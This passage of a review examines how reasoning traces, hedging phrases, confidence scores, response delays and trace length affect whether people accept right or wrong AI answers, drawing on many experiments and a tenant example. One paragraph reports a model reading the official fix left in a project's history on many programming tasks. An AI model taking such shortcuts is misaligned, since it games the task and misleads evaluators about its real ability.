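The choice between a full trace and two-sided arguments depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. People who saw traces accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people who saw two-sided arguments. If a model is right 80% of the time, people with traces would accept about 5.8 more right answers and 1.4 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Two-sided arguments are the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as rejecting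 a right one, as it clearly is for the tenant, who has two months' rent at stake.

That calculation treats the percentages as exact, but they are very uncertain. The fall in *W* from 54.2% to 46.9% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Researchers would need about 800 judgments of wrong answers per group to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of seven points. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would take 200 people per group instead of 25, and more if each person's judgments tend to go the same way. Two-sided arguments are easy to produce and look promising enough to justify a trial of that size.

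### Errors that readers miss

A trace can help readers catch a wrong answer only if they notice the flaw in its reasoning. Park and colleagues examined this in their experiment with 800 people. Each participant saw a picture, a short description of a situation and an AI's verdict on whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The AI's reasoning appeared below the verdict, and the researchers had either left it sound or edited it to contain one kind of error. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

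| | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (out of 7) | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% for sound reasoning is a false-alarm rate. Compared with that rate, people reported an error 54 percentage points more often when the reasoning contained a contradiction, but only 24 points more often when something was missing.

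Omissions are hard to notice because readers see only what was included. Readers may also assume that the writer left out a step because it was obvious. For example, the tenant's trace could explain the landlord's duty to find a new tenant carefully, with every sentence true, but leave out the question of whether the lease has an early termination clause. To spot the problem, the tenant would need to know that such clauses exist, in which case he might not have needed to ask.

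Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six AI models. When asked to check the edited reasoning, the models also missed omissions, catching between 30% and 68% of them. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. A prompt listing all the types of error gave 79% detection and 20% false alarms, which is a better balance for most purposes.

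People who missed an error rated the verdict and the system about as highly as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error gave much lower ratings. This suggests that readers respond to faults they notice, and that the main problem is failing to notice them. The result isn't proof, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for faults.

The tone of the reasoning also affected how often participants reported errors. The researchers added words such as "definitely" and "without doubt" to some versions and "might" and "perhaps" to others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with the hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with the confident wording. Their trust and agreement ratings hardly changed, so a designer who relied on those ratings alone would have missed the problem with the confident version.

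These results concern errors in the reasoning rather than in the answer. The verdicts were moral judgments, and the researchers counted one as correct if it matched a benchmark's label, which some participants might reasonably have disputed. Someone could also notice a missing premise and still accept the verdict, perhaps for a better reason than the AI gave.

### The formats people prefer

One way to help people find errors in a model's reasoning trace is to rewrite it more clearly. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to understand and more frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards, even though the raw traces were the most useful for training other models. A trace that helps a model reach the right answer may not be a good explanation for people.

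Clearer text doesn't necessarily lead to better judgments. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people read reasoning about mathematical word problems. They found a version rewritten for users more useful and easier to follow, but they judged answers no more accurately and were no more likely to correct mistakes. The rewritten explanations were much longer, which may have offset some of the benefit.

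Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, factual research or logic. Some solutions were correct, and others contained one error the researchers had inserted. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say there was none.

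| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Found the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

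The favourite format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. A plan can make reasoning look well organised, but it also gives the reader more to check, and an error may be harder to locate when the same idea appears in both the plan and the solution. The plain list of steps did best on both measures of error detection, and participants also found it the easiest to understand.

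The mismatch between preference and performance that Lim and colleagues describe is less stark than the word suggests. The plan won 13 votes and the plain list, which was the best format for finding errors, won 11, so the list would have been the favourite if two people had chosen it instead of the plan. Participants most often said that the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate. This format produced the most false alarms, but people found the error in it more than 90% of the time, so their choice wasn't a bad one.

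The percentages also come from small samples. Each format had fewer than 30 judgments of sound reasoning, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about two false alarms against five. Only two formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, included errors in the factual research problems, which makes them harder to compare with the rest. The experiment doesn't establish that a plain list is always best, but it gives designers a reason not to choose a format by asking users which they like.

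### "Let me double-check"

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me double-check", where the model seems to stop and reconsider. Readers can take these phrases, like pauses, as signs of either doubt or care.

Felder and colleagues saw both reactions among 18 people who studied traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each person read three traces, one as plain text and two in interactive displays that grouped the steps into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and verifying it. Verification made up 65% of the steps in the trace for a simple arithmetic problem and 88% in the trace for a question about the dates of a medieval war.

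Some participants said that the repeated self-checks and hesitations made them doubt the answer. Most of the others said they became more confident because they now understood how the model had got its result. The interviews don't show whether the self-checks themselves reassured these participants or whether the reasoning was simply easier to follow. Doubt and confidence are both reasonable reactions, because a check can find a mistake or confirm that there is none. Readers can't tell from one trace whether models check themselves more when they are about to be wrong.

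When participants read the trace as plain text, they typically misjudged the share spent on verification by 14.6 percentage points. The typical error fell to 0.3 points with the interactive displays, which showed the share directly. People also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy when they used the displays. Of the 18 participants, 17 preferred one of the displays to the plain text, which one person compared to "a book without chapters". With the displays, several realised that the model had solved the problem early and spent the rest of the trace going over it again.

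A display like this could correct a false impression of effort. If the tenant knew that most of a long trace was repeated checking of a simple sum, he might be less impressed by its length. But Felder and colleagues couldn't tell whether their displays reduce overreliance, because the questions were so easy to check that people hardly needed the trace. Participants correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the two displays.

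### When a trace can help

For a trace to help someone reject a wrong answer, the error has to show in it and the reader has to be able to recognise it. A simple model makes this more precise. Imagine a user who accepts every answer unless something in the trace looks wrong. Let *v* be the share of wrong answers whose traces contain a visible error, *d* the chance that the user spots such an error, and *f* the chance of a false alarm when the trace looks sound. If right answers always come with sound traces, then

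- *R* = 1 − *f*
- *W* = 1 − *v* × *d* − (1 − *v*) × *f*
- discrimination = *R* − *W* = *v* × (*d* − *f*)

Because the two factors multiply, the trace is useless if either is zero. If wrong answers come with reasoning that looks flawless, *v* is zero and even an expert gains nothing from reading it. If users flag sound and faulty reasoning equally often, *d* equals *f* and the trace doesn't help them, however many errors are visible.

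At Park's detection rates, discrimination would rise from zero to about 27 points if half of all wrong answers came with a contradiction in the trace, and to about 12 points if they came with an omission instead. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a trace also makes users more willing to accept answers in general, as the hiring experiment suggests.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But when the explanation of a wrong answer contained inconsistencies, people relied on that answer less. Designers who smooth out a model's reasoning trace may therefore remove inconsistencies that would have warned users.

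Summaries pose a similar problem because they have to leave things out. A reader who finds a step missing can't tell whether the model skipped it or it was left out of the summary. The summary may also omit the sentence that contained the mistake. This could be one reason summaries raised trust without improving scores on the logic problems, though nobody has tested this directly.

The evidence that readers need to be able to check the trace is less clear. In Palod's experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. Those who said they knew the answer did worse with a trace, at 63.6% compared with 80.0%. This group was very small, so the difference may be chance. Knowing the answer is also different from being able to check the steps. A trace can't help someone who already knows the answer, but it can mislead them.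 It should be most useful to people who couldn't have worked out the answer but can recognise a false step.

The tenant can check some parts of the model's reasoning himself. If the trace says that his lease has no early termination clause, he can check the lease, but if the trace relies on a court ruling, he probably can't tell whether the ruling exists or applies to him. A designer could therefore show the assumptions that the user can check, such as what the lease says and where the flat is, rather than a general account of the model's reasoning. This would also give the tenant a chance to mention the friend who wants to move in.

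Making an answer easier to check doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they find. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance.

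## Wording doubt and hesitation

The tenant's answer began with "probably not the full amount". He will see a hedge like this even if he never opens the model's reasoning, and a designer can reword it at almost no cost. The wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on a trivia answer after each of dozens of opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, yet the figures are 32 points apart. (All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so chance may explain some of the gap.)

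### "I'm not sure, but it seems"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early controlled test with realistic answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

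| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

In one study, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate in their own answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had similar effects, but these were not statistically significant. Microsoft cites the study and suggests first-person hedges in its design guidance, but also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

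The first-person and impersonal hedges did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the case for "I" over "it" is weaker than it looks. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answers that contained it, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered agreement from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The clearest difference is that people who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system.

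People also explained the AI's doubt differently depending on how it was worded. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear" may suggest that nobody knows the answer, which would make checking seem pointless.

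### How a random hedge can help

Hedges placed at random made people more accurate, which is odd because such hedges don't indicate which answers are wrong. They may have led people to check the answers, and a web search can help show which ones are wrong. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, the share of people who said they had used their own web search rose from 23.0% to 34.1%.

The benefit also extended to answers without a hedge. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of the others, compared with 63.9% for people who saw only plain answers. Seeing some hedges may have made people warier of the whole system.

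In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong answers separately. The table restates their results as acceptance rates and adds *d′*, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and *c*, which is lower when people were more willing to accept answers.

| | Right answers accepted (*R*) | Wrong answers accepted (*W*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
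| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Both hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more percentage points than acceptance of right ones. But people accepted nearly all the right answers to begin with, and a small drop from such a high rate is a larger shift on the normal curve. A fall from 92% to 89% is about as large as one from 56% to 48%. By that measure, a hedge on a particular answer made people less ready to accept it and hardly better at judging whether it was right. The impersonal hedge may even have made their judgment worse, though these estimates are too rough to be sure.

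### The same hedge on right and wrong answers

Many users won't search, or won't know what to search for. For them, a hedge that appears equally on right and wrong answers is nearly useless. Take the user from the invented example, who accepts 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and suppose that a hedge on every answer lowers both figures by 20 points:

- without the hedge, discrimination = 75% − 50% = 25 points
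- with the hedge, discrimination = 55% − 30% = 25 points

The user accepts fewer wrong answers only by accepting fewer right ones too. If the model is right 80 times out of 100, the user's correct decisions fall from 70 to 58. An equal drop in the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers improves the user's accuracy only when the model is wrong more than half the time. The AI in Kim's experiment was wrong exactly half the time, so an equal drop would have left accuracy unchanged.

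More generally, suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by *x* points wherever it appears, and let *h*_R and *h*_W be the shares of right and wrong answers that carry it. Then

change in discrimination = *x* × (*h*_W − *h*_R)

Whether a hedge helps at all depends on where it appears, while its wording determines *x*. If the same 20-point hedge appeared on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, discrimination would rise by 10 points. When a hedge appears in the wrong places, strong wording does more harm than mild wording.

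Language models have often hedged in the wrong places. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models hedge too little and use hedging words inconsistently. In one of the experiments it covers, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. Other systems hedge very often. Biswas and Lin detected uncertain wording in 62% of Grok's replies in their collection of real conversations. If 80% of Grok's replies were right, at least 42 of every 62 hedged replies would be right.

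Users may come to treat such wording as a formality. A few of Kim's participants already thought the AI was hedging to avoid liability or because its makers had restricted medical advice. The note at the end of the tenant's answer, that the rule varies by place, is true of almost any question about tenancy law, so it doesn't help him judge this answer. A hedge about the specific missing fact, such as whether his lease has an early termination clause, would at least give him something to look up.

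In the real conversations, users checked answers slightly more often after replies with uncertain wording. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher after these replies, and the same ratio for users who disputed the answer was 4% higher. In conversations about technical help, requests for support were 8% higher and disputes 14% lower, so users may have taken the hedge as an invitation to look into the problem together. These are only correlations, and models may hedge more on questions that would have led to a follow-up anyway.

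### A score in place of a phrase

The closest follow-up to Kim's experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), replaced the phrases with numbers. It showed 192 people eight hard medical questions, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

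| | No score | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*R*) | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted (*W*) | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Discrimination | 31 points | 22 points | 30 points | 31 points |
| Final answers that were right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the scores made people more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall, and the whole-answer score had no reliable effect on agreement. With the whole-answer score, people's agreement depended less on whether the AI was right, but this could be chance, since the difference between the groups was not significant.

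A score can raise trust in an answer, as a short red bar does, whereas "I'm not sure" can only lower it. The researchers deliberately kept scores that were overconfident on wrong answers, because current models often produce them. The shading can also mislead, because it shows how likely the model was to choose each word. That probability can be low when the model is split between two synonyms, even if it is certain of the fact.

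A display of doubt can evidently replace checking as well as prompt it. With the step-by-step diagram, people clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a score, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge reliability from the diagram itself, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

This study tested scores rather than sentences, so it is not a replication of Kim's result and does not show whether a first-person hedge would still raise accuracy with a newer model.

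### The model's confidence and the reader's

Placing hedges better requires some information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Models have more of this information than their answers convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), measured the difference.

Researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to their chosen answers on multiple-choice exam questions. For trivia questions, they asked a version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". People then read each model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

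Steyvers and colleagues compared the two sets of estimates using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers about 0.6. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap.

They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence was further from the actual share of right answers than the models' confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

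In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had been told to write in an unsure, somewhat sure or sure tone. Some were long, some were short, and some were only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People believed the sure versions most and the unsure ones least. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the single sentence. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

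### Why length persuades

Readers probably treat an explanation's length as a sign of effort, like the hours spent on a poem or a piece of armour, because they can see it even when they can't judge the explanation. Length is a fair guide to how much a person knows, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to write. A language model can write a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so the length of its explanation doesn't show whether it knows the subject, but readers still rely on it.

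Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggest that people read the explanations superficially and relied on simple features of the text. They mention research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same. In their own experiment, the longer texts contained more content and the bare sentence gave no reasons, so people may have been giving credit for reasons as well as for effort.

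Training could make the problem worse, because developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose longer, more detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues also suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever explanation best fits that answer, much as people justify choices they have already made.

People may benefit more from text they can check than from additional text. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

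### Matching the words to the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that followed the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. They kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This is good evidence that it matters where hedges are placed, although no participant used a system that hedged this way throughout.

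Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. People who know that an answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other three options is correct. The tenant is in a better position because he doesn't have to supply an answer himself. If he learns that the chatbot's answer is doubtful, he can ask a housing adviser before he stops paying rent.

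Instructing a model to sound unsure can also add mistakes. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the model is asked what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Designers who want to change only the tone should check that the model still gives the same reasons.

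### One sentence after the reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) isolated tone more cleanly by ending the model's reasoning with an added sentence that expressed either certainty or hesitation about it. A third version had no added sentence. Each of the 68 participants checked six facts with an AI's help and accepted or rejected its answers.

| | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
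| Hesitant sentence | 84% |
| No added sentence | 91% |
| Confident sentence | 96% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

One sentence therefore changed acceptance by 12 points, more than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The confident sentence also raised trust in the AI system. Like the confident wording that made flaws harder to spot in Park's experiment, it took no effort to add and was no evidence that the reasoning was sound.

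The lower acceptance rates don't necessarily reflect better judgment. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning places the city in California. If the bad reasoning or hesitant wording leads someone to reject that answer, they have rejected a correct one. The published rates don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't show whether either sentence increased overreliance.

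The researchers also varied when the reasoning appeared. Acceptance was 89% when the reasoning came with the answer, 95% when it came after a short delay and 88% when people had to press a button to see it. These differences were not significant, but each group had only 22 or 23 people. The margin of error on the difference between any two groups is therefore roughly eight to ten points, so the delay may still have had a modest effect.

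### When a voice says "um"

A spoken answer can convey hesitation through sounds as well as words. An "um" before an answer suggests doubt when it comes from a person, but when it comes from a voice assistant, it could also be a polite way to keep the conversation going or a way to cover for a slow connection.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Katebi and colleagues, 2025) studied the last of these uses. People in virtual reality talked to nine characters run by a language model, which replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. While people waited, the character stood still, showed a rotating icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

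Longer delays made the characters seem slower and worsened people's impressions of them, especially beyond four seconds. Spoken fillers with gestures made replies seem quicker, particularly after long delays, but the icon and sound made no significant difference. The fillers ranged from "Uhmmm", which can sound like doubt, to "Hmm, one moment", which is more like a polite request to wait. Each character picked one at random, so the results don't show which kind helped.

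According to earlier research that Maslych and colleagues review, a simple "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while "let me think" with a suitable gesture does not. People can also take a pause of about five seconds as a negative reply, so if the tenant asks aloud whether he may leave early, he might mistake a slow connection for a "no".

Hesitation can also make a machine seem more competent. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played an online game in which they and a speech agent took turns describing objects on a grid. For some, the agent spoke fluently, and for others it began with "uh" or "um". Both groups had similar expectations of the agent's competence and dependability before the game. Afterwards, the fluent agent's rating had fallen, while the hesitant agent's had held steady. The researchers had expected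 hesitation to make an agent seem less competent.

Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither player could see everything. They analysed data from only 56 people and did not interview them, so this explanation is a guess. They also warn against using "um" to influence how competent an agent seems in areas such as healthcare and finance.

Listeners may also take an "um" as a sign that they are talking to a person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which tested synthetic voices in phone scams, people described fillers, pauses and stutters as natural and genuine, and some found a very smooth voice suspicious. A scammer could exploit this by adding a few stumbles to a synthetic voice. But Jacka's participants, who knew they were talking to a machine, did not find the hesitant agent reliably more human.

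None of these three experiments measured whether people accepted wrong answers. Researchers could test how listeners interpret an "um" by comparing it with an equally long silence before both right and wrong answers. If listeners hear doubt, they should accept fewer answers after the "um" than after the silence. If they think it covers for lag, the wait should feel shorter and acceptance should stay the same. When a designer uses "um" to fill slow replies, listeners who hear doubt would trust the assistant less whenever its servers were busy, whether or not its answers were right.

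## Checking whether time and reasoning length track error

In most chatbot experiments, the waits were unrelated to whether the answer was right. But in ordinary use, a reasoning model takes longer on some questions than on others. If errors tend to be more common after longer waits, a user could take a long wait as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

### A better answer that is less likely to be right

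In another invented example, a chatbot answers 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard.

| | 100 easy questions | 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time the model takes | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Right answers | 95 | 70 |
| Right answers if stopped after 5 seconds | 95 | 50 |

The extra 35 seconds turn 20 wrong answers into right ones, but an answer that took 40 seconds is still six times as likely to be wrong as one that took 5. The extra time improves the answer, and it also shows that the question was hard. Users can easily confuse the benefit of the extra time with what it shows about the question, because they never see the hasty answer the model would have given to the same question.

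Suppose a user takes a long wait as a sign of care, and so accepts 90% of the slow answers but only 70% of the quick ones. The shares of right and wrong answers accepted are then

- *R* = (0.7 × 95 + 0.9 × 70) ÷ 165 = 78%
- *W* = (0.7 × 5 + 0.9 × 30) ÷ 35 = 87%

This user accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, with a discrimination of −9 points. A user with the opposite habit, accepting 90% of quick answers and 70% of slow ones, would score +9. So a genuine wait can do harm that a uniform delay can't, if people trust slow answers more even though those answers are more often wrong.

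### How well length separates right from wrong

Researchers usually measure the length of the reasoning trace instead of the time. They test how well length signals error using the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a shorter trace than a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In the invented example, the AUC for time is 0.72, counting ties as half.

Real models come close to that. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, an open model, with ten sets of questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted errors about as well as asking the model how confident it was, and adding the two measures together usually worked better than using either alone.

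| Test | AUC of trace length |
|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues, one 32-billion-parameter model, ten question sets | 0.62 to 0.81, average 0.73 |
| Pandey and colleagues, seven models, three multiple-choice tests | average 0.70 |
| Althoubi, eight models, open-ended mathematics | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Althoubi, eight models, multiple choice | 0.52 to 0.80 |

The second row comes from *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), and the last two come from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi attributes the gap between the last two rows to the format of the questions. Trace length varies widely on open-ended mathematics problems, but often doesn't on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, which count as right answers.

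Reasoning length might only reflect how difficult a question is. Devic and colleagues tested this by sorting 10,000 mathematics questions by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o. Length still predicted errors among questions of similar difficulty, though less well among the hardest ones. They credit reasoning training with making length informative, but Althoubi found the strongest signal on one mathematics test in Gemma-3-27B, which had no such training.

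An AUC of 0.7 is useful but modest. If a user picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one will have the longer trace about three times in ten. In Steyvers's experiments, people who read a model's explanation scored only about 0.6, so counting words might work better than reading them, although the questions and models were different. But for one small model that Devic and colleagues trained, the median trace was 921 characters for right answers to trivia questions and 1,093 for wrong ones, so a user who sees a single trace of 1,000 characters can't tell much from its length.

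The pattern can also disappear or reverse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models did slightly better when their reasoning traces were longer, though the link was too weak for length to be a good guide to the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 out of 1 on the quarter of cases with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The task was to find causes and effects in a text, and thoroughness may help more with that than with a quiz.

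### Long attempts at the same question

The extra 35 seconds helped in the invented example, but a model may also write more on one attempt at a question than on another because it has gone wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) gave two small models 150 mathematics problems ten times each and kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts. The wrong attempts were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than the right attempts at the same problem.

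People seem to behave differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. Among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about 27% longer on it than those who failed, partly because some who failed gave up early. Among the models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares different models, some of which may be both wordier and less accurate. On a third set of problems, about relations between things, the models' successful attempts were longer when Wang analysed them separately.

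If this difference is general, it could mislead users. Someone who has watched colleagues struggle with a problem has learned that those who keep working tend to solve it. A reasoning model doesn't get tired or bored, so its persistence is weaker evidence that it is making progress.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

None of this proves that the extra reasoning caused the errors. To test that, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning themselves. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that do this, using tasks designed to cause mistakes. In one task, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model has to count the fruits despite up to five irrelevant mathematical statements in the prompt. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as the researchers requested more reasoning. In its traces,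 the model identifies the simple answer and then returns to the irrelevant numbers.

The paper's most striking result comes from a different comparison, in which the researchers let DeepSeek-R1 choose how long to reason, took five attempts at each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest attempts to 30% on the longest. The drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's o3-mini solved more logic puzzles at higher reasoning settings, but its longer attempts at the same setting were more likely to be wrong.

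The models were from 2025, and the questions were chosen to cause errors. On standard arithmetic tests, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. But the tenant's question is somewhat like the fruit puzzle. If he pastes in his whole lease, most of it will be irrelevant to leaving early.

### What a higher effort setting buys

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning-effort settings on eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On a set of 89 computer tasks, the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, solved five at "extra high" that it had failed at "high", and failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and in a check with four runs, such reversals were about as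 common as chance would produce. The failures therefore don't show that extra effort made the models worse, but a user who gets one answer can't assume that a higher setting produced a better one.

Even on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of programming tasks, Sol took an average of 14.7 steps at low effort and 28.4 at extra high. Some of the additional work was checking and some was looking for a ready-made answer, but both would have looked like diligence to a user watching. Claude Sonnet 5 checked its work more often at its highest setting, both on tasks that it solved at either setting and on tasks that it failed at both. Sol read the official fix, which was still in the project's history, on 16% of the programming tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high.

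The first bit of reasoning may help much more than the rest. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 simulated decisions about laboratory samples and measured how much each choice lost compared with the best one. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1. The average loss was 0.268 with thinking turned off and 0.057 at low effort. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce the loss further, but high effort raised the longest waits (the slowest 1%) from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

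In a related test, Barazandeh and colleagues measured an answer's value as the gain over rejecting the sample, so any correct rejection counted as zero. By this measure, Haiku's answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth about ten times as much as those with none. Haiku evidently thought longest where accepting was worthwhile, but this doesn't mean that its slow answers were more often right.

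### "Maybe", "wait" and "I'm not sure"

Counting words of doubt in a trace may not predict errors any better than measuring its length. For each of their ten question sets, Devic and colleagues found the single word whose count best predicted one model's errors, and in seven sets it was "maybe". These counts had an average AUC of 0.72, almost the same as length, even though the researchers had the advantage of picking the best word after seeing the results.

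However, longer traces tend to contain more of almost any word. When Althoubi adjusted for length, the AUC for hedging-word counts from one model on mathematics problems fell from 0.81 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. On the visual puzzles, Wang found that wrong traces still contained 0.43 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than correct traces of equal length. Few readers would notice a difference of about one extra word in every 2,300 characters.

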